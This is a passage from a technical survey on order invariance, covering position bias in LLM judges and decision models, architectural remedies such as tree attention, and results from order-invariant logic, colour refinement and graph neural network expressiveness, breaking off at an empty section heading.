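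Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, which contains pairs of answers with a known winner. They report that, compared with listing the answers in random order, PINE raised accuracy on the reasoning pairs from 65.3% to 73.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 78.9% to 87.6% for Llama-3-70B. The random-order figures look too low. The 8B model scored 80.3% with the better answer always first and 66.0% with it always second, so a random mixture should score around the midpoint, 73%. For the 70B model, the midpoint is about 84%. Against these midpoints, PINE's gain is less than one point for the smaller model and about 3.5 points for the larger one.

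The comparison with Parallel Context Windows is clearer. This older method gives all documents the same positions and blocks attention between them, and it scored only 56.5% on the reasoning pairs with Llama-3-8B. Neither method involved retraining, so we can't tell how much of the low score came from losing information and how much from the unfamiliar input.

PINE took about twice as long as an ordinary call for pairs and about eight times as long for 20 documents. For a pair, asking in both orders takes about as long as PINE. For 20 documents, PINE is much faster than averaging over every order, and no number of rotations would give the same guarantee. Like Set-Based Prompting, PINE requires control over the model's positions and attention, so people who use a closed model through a commercial service can't apply it.

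### Order-invariant decision models

In 2026 researchers applied the same ideas to decision models such as Jev, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) found that order sensitivity grows with the number of options. In the worst order tested, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options, but only 44.2% with 151.

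They then compared eight remedies on one 1.7-billion-parameter model, using seven datasets. One of them, tree attention, treats the options as parallel branches that start from the same position. Each branch can attend to the question but not to the other branches, as in Set-Based Prompting, and a final token attends to all the branches. The table shows some of the results. The drop is average accuracy minus the share of questions the model answered correctly in every order tested.

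| Method | Average accuracy | Drop | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 67.9% | 10.4 points | 1× |
| Average over eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 points | 8× |
| Shortlist, then average over its rotations | 68.5% | 0 | 14–32× |
| Options encoded without the question | 60.5% | 0 | 1× |
| Tree attention, added after training | 66.8% | 0 | 1× |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 0 | 1× |

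Tree attention made each training step about 20% slower but had little effect on inference speed for short questions. It removed the order effect without lowering average accuracy when the model was trained with it. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points without that training, so most of this small loss seems to come from unfamiliar input.

*Seeing the Options* (2026) describes two systems that use other methods in the table. Runoff first scores each option separately and keeps a shortlist, then compares the shortlisted options by rotating them through every position. This is invariant only if the rotations start from an order that the options themselves determine, such as the order of their scores. JEVA encodes each option without the question or the other options. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, this restriction was the most damaging. On questions that ask which option is not true, accuracy was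 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model.

Preventing the options from attending to one another did far less harm than preventing them from attending to the question. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (2026) notes that later options in an ordinary decoder can draw information from earlier ones. Tree attention gives up that information and leaves all comparison of the options to the final token, much as Deep Sets leaves it to ρ. Unlike ρ, which receives only a single sum, the final token can attend to all the options again in every layer.

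For most questions in these tests, a model can check each option against the question separately. A judge comparing two long answers may have to match their claims line by line, and the tests do not show how well tree attention would do at this kind of matching.

Cheng and colleagues give an example in which the model does need to relate the items to each other. They treated an image and the question about it as two units that could appear in either order. With shared positions and attention blocked between the units, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 56.5% of one benchmark's questions correctly. Allowing the image and the question to attend to each other raised this to 79.9%. They kept the causal mask within each unit, so tokens with the same position could still have different vectors. In the Paris and London example, "Paris" would attend to "awful" in one case and "great" in the other.

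Without retraining, shared positions with blocked attention made answers more consistent in all 24 combinations of model and test, but lowered average accuracy in 18. Cheng and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by training the modified model to match the original model's probabilities, changing only its attention weights. This training needed no answer key and only one order per question. Averaged over the tests, the share of questions answered correctly in every order was 2 to 4 percentage points higher than after training on the correct answers.

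A design has to remove the order from every part of the network. *Maya a1* (2026) describes a decision model whose final scoring layers treat every slot alike, but the order can still enter through its earlier layers, which use ordinary positions. Removing only some of the order information can make a model more sensitive to order. Cheng and colleagues assigned the answer options given to LLaVA-1.5-7B a fixed internal order based on their content. Applying this order to both the positions and the mask raised the share of questions with the same answer in all 24 orderings of the options from 49.3% to 96.0%. The share fell to 20.0% when they applied it only to the positions and to 26.7% when they applied it only to the mask.

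### Why a decoder cannot sort its list in place

These designs all change the mask, the positions or both. An ordinary decoder could also become invariant by learning to rearrange the items internally into a canonical order before judging them. Alur and colleagues proved a limit on this. Their network receives a description of the shuffle, followed by the shuffled list, and must reproduce the original list in a block of its internal vectors, with one item per slot. No tokens follow the list, so the restored items have to fit into the shuffled list's slots or earlier ones.

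The theorem covers causal decoders made only of attention layers. For any number of layers, any fixed weights and any shuffle that changes the order, there is a list that the network fails to restore.

To see why, suppose the original list is A, B and the shuffled list is B, A. To restore the original, the network has to put A in slot 1, but the causal mask prevents slot 1 from reading slot 2. If C replaces A in the input, the vectors in slot 1 stay the same in every layer, although that slot should now hold C. Undoing any shuffle means moving at least one item to an earlier slot, so the same problem always arises.

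Two layers are enough without the mask, and also with it if the prompt ends with one blank scratch token for each item. In the first layer, each item picks up the part of the description that gives its original slot. In the second, each scratch token attends to the item that belongs in its place. The mask allows this because the scratch tokens come after the whole list.

Alur and colleagues also trained small networks to restore lists of ten items. The error was about 2.5 with the mask, the same as for random guessing, and about 0.00015 without it. They did not train a network with scratch tokens, so for that case they showed only that suitable weights exist.

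The theorem's network leaves out the feed-forward blocks that real transformers have between attention layers. This doesn't weaken the impossibility result, because those blocks process each token separately and can't pass information back to an earlier slot. The network also receives the shuffle as part of its input, which makes the task easier than finding a canonical order from the items alone. This limits what the two successful constructions show, because neither has to compute the right order.

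A decoder can still give an order-invariant verdict. The verdict comes from the last token, which can attend to the entire list, and it does not require a sorted copy. Suppose each item is a single token, and one attention layer without positional encoding gives the best item a much higher raw score than the others. The last token's vector will then be close to the best item's, wherever that item appears in the list. For longer items, Set-Based Prompting is an example, because it keeps only connections that the causal mask already allows.

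A model that reasons in writing can also copy the items in alphabetical order before comparing them, since everything it writes comes after the list. Alur and colleagues conjecture that reasoning tokens may help partly by providing this kind of space, even when their content is meaningless. The flip rates of current judges show that ordinary training often does not lead a decoder to an invariant verdict, even though it could reach one.

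### Rounding and exact invariance

The proofs of invariance assume exact arithmetic, but reordering the options can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can change how the results are rounded. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

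Cheng and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B shared positions and blocked attention, then asked it 75 questions with the answer options in all 24 orders. In BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used for language models, it chose the same option every time on 70 of the questions (93.3%). Its answers to the other five changed because of rounding alone. With 32-bit numbers, none changed, although tiny differences in the probabilities remained. The unmodified model's answers still changed on more than half of the questions with 32-bit numbers, so extra precision does not replace the change in structure.

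Higher precision makes such flips rarer but can't rule them out when two options are almost tied, and 32-bit weights take twice as much memory as 16-bit ones. Cheng and colleagues also tried fixing the order of the arithmetic. Their program sorted the options by a hash of their content, computed attention in that order and put the results back in their original places. The probabilities were then identical however the options were ordered, even in BF16.

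*DeciForm* (2026), another design for decision models, also arranges the options in a canonical order before computing. It breaks exact ties by the options' content, not their position. If two options have the same text, content can't break the tie, but both choices mean the same thing.

The canonical order affects only the rounding, because the options already share their positions and cannot attend to one another. Sorting the items in an ordinary prompt, by contrast, would give some of them better positions than others.

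## Order-invariant queries in logic

An order-invariant query may use the order of its input as long as the order does not change the answer, whereas a network built to ignore order cannot use it at all. Logicians have shown what using the order adds to such queries, and that no program can always tell whether a query is order-invariant.

### First-order logic with an order

A structure is a set of elements with named relations on it. A graph, for example, has vertices as its elements and one relation, E(x, y), which holds when an edge joins x and y. First-order logic builds sentences from a structure's relations, equality, the connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and the quantifiers "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀). The sentence

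∃x ∃y ∃z (E(x, y) ∧ E(y, z) ∧ E(z, x))

is true in a graph exactly when the graph contains a triangle. The quantifiers range over single elements and not over sets of elements.

The truth of this sentence does not depend on how a computer stores the graph. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one produces the other. *A Tutorial on Order-Invariant Logics* (Schweikardt, 2015) defines a graph property as one that two isomorphic graphs either both have or both lack. If a query returns vertices instead of yes or no, renaming the graph's vertices has to rename the answer in the same way. The first condition corresponds to invariance and the second to equivariance.

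Suppose sentences may also use a symbol < for a linear order, which lists all the elements from first to last. A sentence φ is order-invariant if, for every finite structure A and any two linear orders <₁ and <₂ on its elements,

(A, <₁) ⊨ φ if and only if (A, <₂) ⊨ φ,

where ⊨ means that the sentence is true in the structure.

"The first vertex has a neighbour" is not order-invariant. In a graph with vertices a, b and c and a single edge between a and b, it is true if a comes first and false if c does. "Some edge joins a vertex to a later vertex" is order-invariant, because under any order every edge joins an earlier vertex to a later one. It is equivalent to "there is an edge", which doesn't mention the order. The interesting order-invariant sentences are those with no order-free equivalent.

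A program can evaluate an order-invariant sentence using whatever order the data is stored in. One evaluation is enough, whereas symmetrising an order-sensitive model takes a call for every order.

### What an order makes possible

First-order logic cannot express that some path leads from x to y, because the path may have any length. Least fixed point logic extends first-order logic with relations defined by induction, such as

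R(x, y) ← E(x, y) ∨ ∃z (R(x, z) ∧ E(z, y)).

The relation R starts empty, and the rule adds pairs until no new ones appear. With n elements there are only n² pairs, so this takes at most n² rounds. A program can therefore evaluate any sentence of this logic in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the structure's size.

The Immerman–Vardi theorem is the converse for ordered structures: least fixed point logic can express every property that a program can check in polynomial time. The proof describes the program's run inside the logic. If the run on a structure with n elements takes up to nᵏ steps, the description needs about nᵏ time stamps and memory addresses, and sequences of k elements can serve as both. With ten ordered elements, for example, the sequences of three elements can act as the numbers from 000 to 999. An inductive definition then gives the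 contents of the memory at each time from the contents one step earlier.

Without an order, there would be no first or next address. Barceló and Libkin (2016), in *Order-Invariant Types and Their Applications*, point out that any order will do, since it is needed only for the simulation and a program always receives its input in some order.

Checking whether a set has an even number of elements is a simple case. Let O contain the first element and, by induction, every element two places after a member of O. The number of elements is even exactly when the last element is not in O. The order affects which elements belong to O, but not whether the last one does. Without an order, least fixed point logic cannot express this property, because the elements of a bare set are indistinguishable.

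Fagin's theorem, as Aoki (2025) recalls in *Local-Order-Invariant Logic on Classes of Bounded Degree*, equates NP with existential second-order logic. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Sentences of existential second-order logic assert that there are relations for which a given first-order statement holds. For instance, a graph is three-colourable if there are three sets of vertices such that every vertex belongs to exactly one set and no edge joins two vertices in the same set.

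This logic needs no built-in order because a sentence can assert that one exists:

∃< (< is a linear order ∧ …).

First-order logic can express the conditions for a linear order: no element comes before itself, one of any two different elements comes before the other, and the relation is transitive. The rest of the sentence asserts that some run of the program accepts when it reads the structure in that order. Every linear order meets these conditions, and all give the same answer if the property is the same for isomorphic structures. An inductive definition can't introduce an order this way, because it has to build its relations from the structure and can't pick a first element from several that are exactly alike.

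### Gurevich's example

Yuri Gurevich found an order-invariant first-order sentence that has no order-free equivalent on finite structures. He never published it, but it is now a textbook example.

It concerns Boolean algebras. The Boolean algebra on a finite set X has all the subsets of X as its elements and one relation, ⊆ ("is a subset of"). Its atoms are the subsets with exactly one member. A first-order formula can define them as the elements with exactly one proper subset, the empty set.

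If X = {a, b, c, d}, the algebra has 16 elements and four atoms. An order on the 16 elements also puts the atoms in order, say {a}, {b}, {c}, {d}. Gurevich's sentence is true if there is an element s such that

- the first atom is a subset of s,
- the last atom is not, and
- of any two consecutive atoms, exactly one is a subset of s.

Here s = {a, c} meets all the conditions. With only three atoms, in the order {a}, {b}, {c}, the element s would have to include a, leave out b and include c, but it would also have to leave out c because {c} is the last atom. In general, s exists exactly when the number of atoms is even. Changing the order can change s but not whether it exists. The order {b}, {a}, {d}, {c}, for example, gives s = {b, d}.

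Each condition is first-order. For instance, atom q directly follows atom p if p < q and no other atom lies between them. The quantifier ∃s ranges over elements of the algebra, but each is a subset of X. As Ganzow and Rubin explain, this allows the sentence to simulate monadic second-order logic, which extends first-order logic with quantifiers over sets of elements. On a set with only an order, monadic second-order logic can express that the number of elements is even, but first-order logic cannot.

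Logicians use a game between two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, to prove that plain first-order logic cannot express Gurevich's property either. In each of k rounds, Spoiler picks an element from one of two structures and Duplicator picks one from the other. Duplicator wins if the picks correspond at the end. In Boolean algebras, this means that one pick is a subset of another in the first algebra exactly when their counterparts are in the second. If Duplicator can always win, no sentence with up to k nested quantifiers is true in one structure and false in the other.

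One algebra has 2ᵏ atoms, an even number, and the other has 2ᵏ + 1. The picks divide each algebra's atoms into cells, with two atoms in the same cell if they are subsets of exactly the same picks. Duplicator makes sure that, with r rounds left, each cell and its counterpart in the other algebra either have the same number of atoms or both have at least 2ʳ. This is true at the start, when r = k and all the atoms of each algebra are in a single cell.

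Spoiler's next pick splits the cells. If two corresponding cells have the same size, Duplicator copies the split. Otherwise both have at least 2ʳ atoms, so Spoiler's split leaves at least one part with 2ʳ⁻¹ or more. If the other part is smaller, Duplicator matches its size, which leaves at least 2ʳ⁻¹ atoms in the rest of Duplicator's cell. If both parts have 2ʳ⁻¹ or more, Duplicator splits the corresponding cell into two parts with at least 2ʳ⁻¹ atoms each. After the last round, r = 0, so two corresponding cells are either both empty or both non-empty. Whether one pick is a subset of another depends only on which cells are empty, so Duplicator wins. Since this works for every k, no plain first-order sentence expresses the property.

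If the algebras are ordered, the elements picked must also have the same relative order in both. Spoiler can then use Gurevich's sentence to win in a fixed number of rounds, however many atoms there are.

Logicians have since found separating examples that use less than an order. Barceló and Libkin mention one that needs only the successor relation, which links each element to the next, and another that needs only a way to choose an element from a set. In monadic second-order logic, an order also adds expressive power that counting does not. Ganzow and Rubin prove that the order-invariant version of this logic can define a class of graphs that the ordinary version cannot, even with quantifiers that count elements modulo a fixed number.

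### Why the gain disappears when infinite structures count

Gurevich's sentence is order-invariant on finite Boolean algebras but not on infinite ones. One infinite example is the algebra of all sets of natural numbers that are finite or leave out only finitely many numbers. Its atoms are the sets {0}, {1}, {2} and so on. If the order lists the even numbers upwards and then the odd numbers downwards (0, 2, 4, …, 5, 3, 1), the set s would have to include 0, leave out 2, include 4, and so on. Both s and its complement would be infinite, so s would not belong to the algebra, and the sentence is false under this order.

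Suppose instead that we pair each natural number with a different fraction from 0 to 1, using every fraction, and order the numbers by their fractions. Between any two atoms there is another, so no two are consecutive and the third condition excludes nothing. The first atom works as s, so the sentence is true.

No first-order sentence can avoid this problem and still gain from the order. Suppose φ is order-invariant on all structures, finite and infinite. Let φ(<) and φ(<′) be copies of it with different order symbols. Then the implication

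(< is a linear order ∧ φ(<)) → (<′ is a linear order → φ(<′))

is true in every structure. By Craig's interpolation theorem, if an implication α → β between first-order sentences is true in every structure, there is a first-order sentence θ that uses only the symbols common to α and β, such that α → θ and θ → β are also true in every structure. Here the two sides share only the structure's own relations, so θ contains no order symbol. If φ is true in a structure under some order, then θ is true, and if θ is true, then φ is true under every order. The order-free sentence θ is therefore equivalent to φ.

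Craig's theorem requires the implication to be true in infinite structures too. For Gurevich's sentence, the implication is true in every finite structure but fails in the infinite algebra of sets of natural numbers.

### No algorithm recognises order-invariance

Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide whether a first-order sentence has a finite model, meaning a finite structure in which it is true. This is because a sentence can describe a complete run of a given computer program, and such a sentence has a finite model exactly when the program halts.

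It follows that no algorithm can decide whether a sentence is order-invariant. Consider only structures with at least two elements. Trakhtenbrot's result still applies to them, because an algorithm could check the few one-element structures separately. Let φ be a sentence without an order symbol, and let P be a new predicate, that is, a symbol for a set of elements that does not occur in φ. Let ψ be the sentence "φ, and the first element is in P":

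ψ = φ ∧ ∃x (P(x) ∧ ∀y ¬(y < x)).

If φ has no finite model, then ψ is false in every finite structure under every order, so it is order-invariant.

If φ has a finite model, choose an element a of it and let P contain only a. φ remains true because it does not mention P. Then ψ is true if the order begins with a and false if it begins with any other element, so ψ is not order-invariant.

An algorithm that recognises order-invariant sentences could therefore decide whether φ has a finite model, which is impossible. *About the Expressive Power and Complexity of Order-Invariance with Two Variables* (Bednarczyk and Grange, 2025) uses a similar construction with the last element to show how hard the problem is for sentences with only two variables.

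A program can still confirm that a sentence is not order-invariant. It goes through the finite structures by size, tries every pair of orders on each, and stops when two orders give different answers. If the sentence is order-invariant, the search never ends. The search is finite for structures of any one size, so the difficulty comes from having to cover every size.

An ordinary logic has rules for forming sentences, and a program can check whether a string of symbols follows them. No such rules produce exactly the order-invariant sentences. If they did, a program could list these sentences while running the search for disagreements, and every sentence would eventually turn up in one or the other. This would decide order-invariance, which is undecidable. Barceló and Libkin conclude that order-invariant properties do not really form a logic.

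A different logic with a proper grammar might still express the same properties. It would need only one sentence for each property, whereas the definition admits every order-invariant sentence, including "φ, and the first element is in P" for every φ without a finite model. Elberfeld, Frickenschmidt and Grohe (2018), in *Order Invariance on Decomposable Structures*, report that no such logic is known for finite structures in general.

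### Sentences with two variables

Order-invariance becomes decidable if sentences may use only two variables, x and y. They may reuse them, so the formula

∃y (E(x, y) ∧ ∃x (E(y, x) ∧ ∃y E(x, y)))

expresses that three edges in a row lead away from x. But two variables are not enough to express, for example, that a relation is transitive.

The proof by Zeume and Harwath (2018), in *Order-Invariance of Two-Variable Logic is Decidable*, starts from the search for a disagreement. A sentence φ fails to be order-invariant exactly when there is a finite structure with two orders in which

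φ(<₁) ∧ ¬φ(<₂)

is true. For two-variable sentences, Zeume and Harwath showed that an algorithm can decide whether there is such a structure.

Bednarczyk and Grange later found a simpler proof that also limits the size of the structures the algorithm has to search. They first rewrite the combined sentence in a standard form. If it has length L and any disagreement exists, then one exists in a structure with at most about L³ · 2ᴸ elements. For L = 20, that is more than 8 billion, leaving out a constant factor. They also proved that the problem is complete for the complexity class coNExpTime, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time.

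No one knows whether plain first-order logic, with any number of variables, can express everything that order-invariant two-variable sentences can. Bednarczyk and Grange suspect it cannot. They found a two-variable sentence that is order-invariant on a certain class of tree-like structures and has no order-free equivalent there. But the sentence is not order-invariant on all finite structures, so it does not settle the question.

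Restricting the structures instead of the sentences does not make order-invariance decidable, even when the structures are very simple. Zeume and Harwath note that it is still undecidable on coloured stars, which are graphs whose only edges connect a central vertex to every other vertex.

### Order-invariant queries are local

Some limits apply to every order-invariant first-order query, even though no algorithm can recognise all such queries. Schwentick and Grohe (2000), in *Locality of order-invariant first-order formulas*, proved that these queries are local: whether given elements satisfy the query depends only on the part of the structure within a fixed number of steps of them. That number depends on the query but not on the structure.

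For example, take a directed path of 1,000 vertices, and let a be the 300th vertex and b the 700th. Within 100 steps, the surroundings of a and b look the same, so a query that depends only on these surroundings must give the same answer for (a, b) as for (b, a). Such a query cannot express reachability, because the path leads from a to b but not from b to a. The same argument applies to any larger neighbourhood if the path is long enough. Therefore, no order-invariant first-order formula can express reachability.

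This limit is surprising because an order lets a formula compare elements that are far apart in the graph. It is consistent with Gurevich's example. The empty set is a subset of every element of a Boolean algebra, so any two elements are at most two steps apart and a small neighbourhood contains the whole structure.

Plain first-order logic has a similar property for whole sentences, known as Hanf locality. The truth of a sentence depends only on how many elements have each kind of neighbourhood, and all counts above some threshold have the same effect. According to Bednarczyk and Grange, it is not known whether this also holds for order-invariant sentences.

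### Where an order adds nothing

On some classes of structures, every order-invariant first-order sentence has an order-free equivalent. One way to prove this is to find orders that introduce no new differences between structures. Ghasemi and Grange (2026) describe this method in *Order-invariant cluster first-order logic on graph classes of bounded degree*.

Suppose that structures A and B agree on all plain first-order sentences with up to m nested quantifiers, and that each can be given an order so that the ordered structures agree on all sentences with up to k nested quantifiers. Then A and B agree on every order-invariant sentence with up to k nested quantifiers, because the truth value of such a sentence does not depend on the order chosen.

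If the same m works for every such pair in the class, then plain sentences with m nested quantifiers can make every distinction that order-invariant sentences with k can. Only finitely many of these plain sentences differ in meaning, so each such order-invariant sentence is equivalent to some combination of them.

This method has to fail for Boolean algebras. The algebras with 2ᵐ and 2ᵐ + 1 atoms satisfy the same plain sentences with up to m nested quantifiers, but Gurevich's sentence distinguishes them under every order.

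The table combines results that Ghasemi and Grange list with a newer result on shrub-depth that Aoki (2026) proved in *Order-Invariant CFO Contains Local-Order-Invariant FO*.

| Finite structures | What order-invariant first-order logic can express |
|---|---|
| Strings and trees | The same as plain first-order logic |
| Graphs of bounded tree-depth | The same as plain first-order logic |
| Graphs of bounded shrub-depth | The same as plain first-order logic |
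| Graphs of bounded tree width, planar graphs | No more than monadic second-order logic |
| Graphs of bounded degree | No more than monadic second-order logic |
| All finite structures | More than plain first-order logic |

Tree-depth, shrub-depth and tree-width measure how closely a graph resembles a tree. The vertices of a graph of small tree-depth can be arranged in a shallow forest so that every edge joins a vertex to one of its ancestors. In a graph of small shrub-depth, the vertices are the leaves of a shallow tree, and each has one of a few colours. Whether an edge joins two vertices depends only on their colours and their distance in the tree. Graphs of small shrub-depth can therefore have very many edges, including graphs in which every two vertices are neighbours.

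Coloured stars have small tree-depth, so order-invariant first-order sentences express exactly the same properties on them as plain first-order sentences, which don't use an order. No algorithm can decide which sentences are order-invariant on coloured stars, but a program can easily check whether a plain first-order sentence is well formed. Plain first-order logic therefore provides a checkable syntax for the properties that order-invariant sentences express on such classes.

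### Structures of bounded degree

A class of structures has bounded degree if, for some number d, no element in any of the structures is directly related to more than d others. For example, d could be four for road networks in which at most four roads meet at any junction. The Boolean algebras in Gurevich's example do not have bounded degree, since the empty set is related to every other element. Ghasemi and Grange note that all known properties that separate order-invariant from plain first-order logic involve structures with very complex connections, and they suggest bounded degree as a good next case to study.

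The result in the table does not settle this case, because monadic second-order logic is stronger than first-order logic even on graphs of bounded degree. It can express, for instance, that a graph is connected. Earlier work had shown that on such graphs, plain first-order logic can express everything that invariant first-order sentences can express using only the successor relation, not the full order. Bednarczyk and Grange proved the same for order-invariant sentences with two variables, even with counting quantifiers.

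In 2025 Aoki proved a similar result for local orders. A local order gives each element an ordering of its own neighbours but does not order the whole structure. On finite structures with degree at most d, every sentence that is invariant under changes of the local order has an order-free equivalent. The proof uses a theorem by Lindell, Towsner and Weinstein to show that the truth of such a sentence depends only on the number of elements with each kind of neighbourhood, counted up to a threshold. With bounded degree, there are finitely many kinds of neighbourhood of a given radius, so an order-free first-order sentence can list the combinations of counts that make the original sentence true.

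In April 2026 Ghasemi and Grange allowed sentences to use an order on the whole structure but limited the comparisons they could make. In their cluster first-order logic, the variables of a sentence belong to clusters. Each variable after the first in a cluster must be a neighbour of an earlier one in that cluster. A sentence can compare any two variables within a cluster. Between clusters, it can only compare the first variable of a cluster with the variables of the cluster from which it branches off.

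A sentence can therefore express that some vertex of a triangle is ordered between two neighbouring vertices x and y, but not that all three vertices are, because only the first variable of the triangle's cluster can be compared with x and y.

Ghasemi and Grange proved that, on graphs of bounded degree, order-invariant sentences of this logic are no more expressive than plain first-order logic. Their proof orders the vertices of two similar graphs using the same layout. Vertices with rare surroundings come first. Among the rest, several stretches near each end of the order each contain a copy of every small ordered pattern that the common surroundings can form, and the remaining vertices fill the middle. This layout ensures that Duplicator can always find a matching pattern in a version of the game adapted to clusters. Without the limit on degree, the logic can express Gurevich's property.

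They conjectured that their logic could also express everything plain first-order logic can. This was not obvious, because plain first-order sentences can check whether any two variables are neighbours, while cluster logic can do so only within a cluster. Aoki later proved the conjecture and extended it to sentences that use a local order.

The main step is to express that a graph has n vertices with no edge between any two of them. When n = 3 and some connected part of the graph has two vertices at least four steps apart, the shortest path between them has at least five vertices. Its first, third and fifth vertices have no edges between them, since an edge would create a shorter path. The sentence can describe these three vertices within one cluster.

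Otherwise every connected part is small enough for one cluster to explore completely, starting from the part's first vertex in the order. The sentence can determine the largest number of mutually unconnected vertices in each part and add these numbers up. It lists the parts' first vertices in increasing order so that no part is counted twice. The total is the same for every order, although the first vertices may differ.

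Together, these results show that plain first-order logic, its version with local orders and cluster logic have the same expressive power on any class of finite structures of bounded degree. Neither extension allows all the comparisons that a full order does. If degree is unbounded, adding one new element related to all the others turns a local order into a full one, because the new element's neighbours are the entire original structure. If degree is at most d, this is impossible once the structure has more than d elements.

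According to Aoki's 2026 paper, it is still unknown whether full order-invariant first-order logic can express more than plain first-order logic on structures of bounded degree. A proof that local orders can replace a full order on every class of finite structures would show that it cannot.

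## What computing without an order costs

No algorithm can check in general whether a program that uses an order gives the same answer under every order. A program that never receives an order avoids this problem, because its answers are order-invariant by design. But it has to treat elements alike whenever nothing in the structure distinguishes them. For example, it can't begin with "the first vertex" if all the vertices look the same. It therefore can't solve some problems that are easy for a program with an order.

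### Colour refinement

Colour refinement, also known as the one-dimensional Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm, sorts the vertices of a graph into classes without using an order. It starts by giving every vertex the same colour. In each round, two vertices of the same colour stay together only if they have the same number of neighbours of every colour. The algorithm stops when a round splits no colour.

On a path of five vertices, the first round separates the two ends, which have one neighbour each, from the three inner vertices, which have two. The second round separates the middle vertex, whose neighbours are both inner vertices, from the two beside it, which each have an end as a neighbour. The third round changes nothing. The two ends still share a colour because reversing the path swaps them.

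To compare two graphs, a program runs the algorithm on both at once and counts the vertices of each colour in each graph. If the counts differ, the graphs are not isomorphic, but non-isomorphic graphs can also have matching counts.

The standard example of two graphs that the algorithm cannot distinguish is a ring of six vertices and a pair of separate triangles. In both graphs, all six vertices start with the same colour and each has two neighbours. The first round therefore doesn't separate any vertices by colour, and the algorithm stops.

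A program with an order can start at the first vertex and follow the edges. It reaches six vertices in the ring and three in the triangles. A different order changes where the program starts but not how many vertices it reaches, so the program is order-invariant even though it uses the order.

These two graphs can also be distinguished without an order. Least fixed point logic can distinguish them because it can define which vertices a path connects. One-dimensional colour refinement fails because it describes one vertex at a time. The two-dimensional version, which colours pairs of vertices, succeeds because adjacent vertices have a common neighbour in a triangle but not in the ring.

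### Message-passing networks

Graph neural networks usually work by message passing. Each vertex v holds a vector h(v). In every layer it receives a message from each neighbour, adds the messages up and updates its vector:

h′(v) = U(h(v), Σ M(h(v), h(w))),

where the sum runs over the neighbours w of v, and U and M are learned networks. The sum makes the result independent of the order of the neighbours, as in Deep Sets.

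These networks have the same limit as colour refinement. Suppose vertices with the same colour after t rounds have the same vector after t layers. If two vertices also share a colour after the next round, they have the same number of neighbours of each colour, so they receive the same messages and get the same new vector. In the ring and the triangles, all 12 vertices therefore have equal vectors after every layer. Adding up the vectors in each graph doesn't distinguish the two graphs, since both totals are six times the same vector.

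Grohe (2024), in *The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks*, recalls that some message-passing network can distinguish two graphs exactly when colour refinement can. This limit affects real molecules. Decalin consists of two six-carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl consists of two five-carbon rings joined by a bond. In both, two neighbouring carbon atoms each have three carbon neighbours, four atoms are next to these two, and the other four are one step further away. Colour refinement finds the same three classes in both molecules, so a message-passing network that receives only the atoms and bonds must predict the same boiling point for both.

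A wider or deeper network would not help. Peyré (2026), in *Universality and invariance*, separates two questions: which inputs no network of a given design can distinguish, and which functions the design can approximate within that limit. With flexible enough nonlinear functions, message-passing networks can approximate every continuous function that gives the same value for any two graphs they cannot distinguish. They are therefore limited by the information they lose, not by the functions they can apply to the rest. A Deep Sets network with a long enough code can distinguish any two sets, so the loss comes from the relations between the elements.

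### Crossed edges

Fixed-point logic with counting extends least fixed point logic with numbers. Its formulas can count the elements that have some property and do arithmetic with the result, so they can express that a bare set has an even number of elements, which least fixed point logic cannot do without an order. They can also express colour refinement and the versions of it that colour pairs, triples or longer sequences. In 1992 Cai, Fürer and Immerman constructed non-isomorphic graphs that the logic still cannot tell apart.

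Their idea already appears in the ring and the triangles. Both graphs can be built from a single triangle by replacing each vertex with a pair of vertices, named 0 and 1, and each edge with two edges between the pairs. The two edges are parallel if they connect 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, and crossed if they connect 0 to 1 and 1 to 0. If all are parallel, the result is two triangles. If there is one crossing, a walk that starts at a 0 and goes once around the triangle ends at the 1 in the same pair, so all six vertices lie on one ring. A second crossing undoes the first and gives two triangles again.

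So the graph is a ring exactly when the number of crossings is odd. Swapping the names in one pair turns crossed edges into parallel ones, and parallel edges into crossed ones, on both sides of that pair. This changes the number of crossings by two or not at all, so an odd number stays odd and an even number stays even. A program with an order can call the earlier member of each pair 0, count the crossings and check whether the count is odd. The result is the same for every order, even though the count itself depends on the order.

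Cai, Fürer and Immerman used larger base graphs, such as those in which three edges meet at every vertex. Each base vertex becomes three pairs of vertices, one pair for each of its edges, and four extra vertices. If the members of each pair are labelled 0 and 1, each extra vertex has an edge to one member of every pair, in the patterns 000, 011, 101 and 110. Swapping the two members within each of two pairs rearranges these four patterns. Swapping them within only one pair would produce the patterns with an odd number of 1s, so it changes the graph.

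To find out whether such a graph contains an odd number of crossings, an algorithm can write equations in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. It gives each pair a variable. For a base vertex with pairs x, y and z, the equation is

x + y + z = 0,

and for a base edge between pairs x and x′ it is

x + x′ = 0 if the edges are parallel, or x + x′ = 1 if they are crossed.

Every variable occurs in one equation of each kind, so adding the equations gives 0 on the left. The equations can therefore have a solution only if the number of 1s on the right is even. Swapping the names in one pair changes the right side of exactly two equations, one for the vertex and one for the edge, so any naming gives the same answer. With an order to supply the names, the calculation takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

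A method that refers to only a few vertices at a time can't find the crossing. Swapping the members of two pairs at the same base vertex moves a crossing from one edge at that vertex to another, so repeated swaps can move it along any path in the base graph. Suppose a sentence has k variables, and removing any k vertices from the base graph leaves most of the rest connected. Then the crossing can always lie away from the k vertices the variables refer to, and everything near those vertices is the same as in a graph without a crossing. Such a base graph exists for every k, so no single sentence of fixed-point logic with counting can distinguish the graph with a crossing from the graph without one for every base graph. This remains true if the graph comes with an order on the base vertices, provided that nothing distinguishes the two members of a pair.

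The construction is artificial. Grohe proved in the 1990s, for instance, that fixed-point logic with counting expresses every property of planar graphs that a program can check in polynomial time.

### Symmetric circuits and ranks

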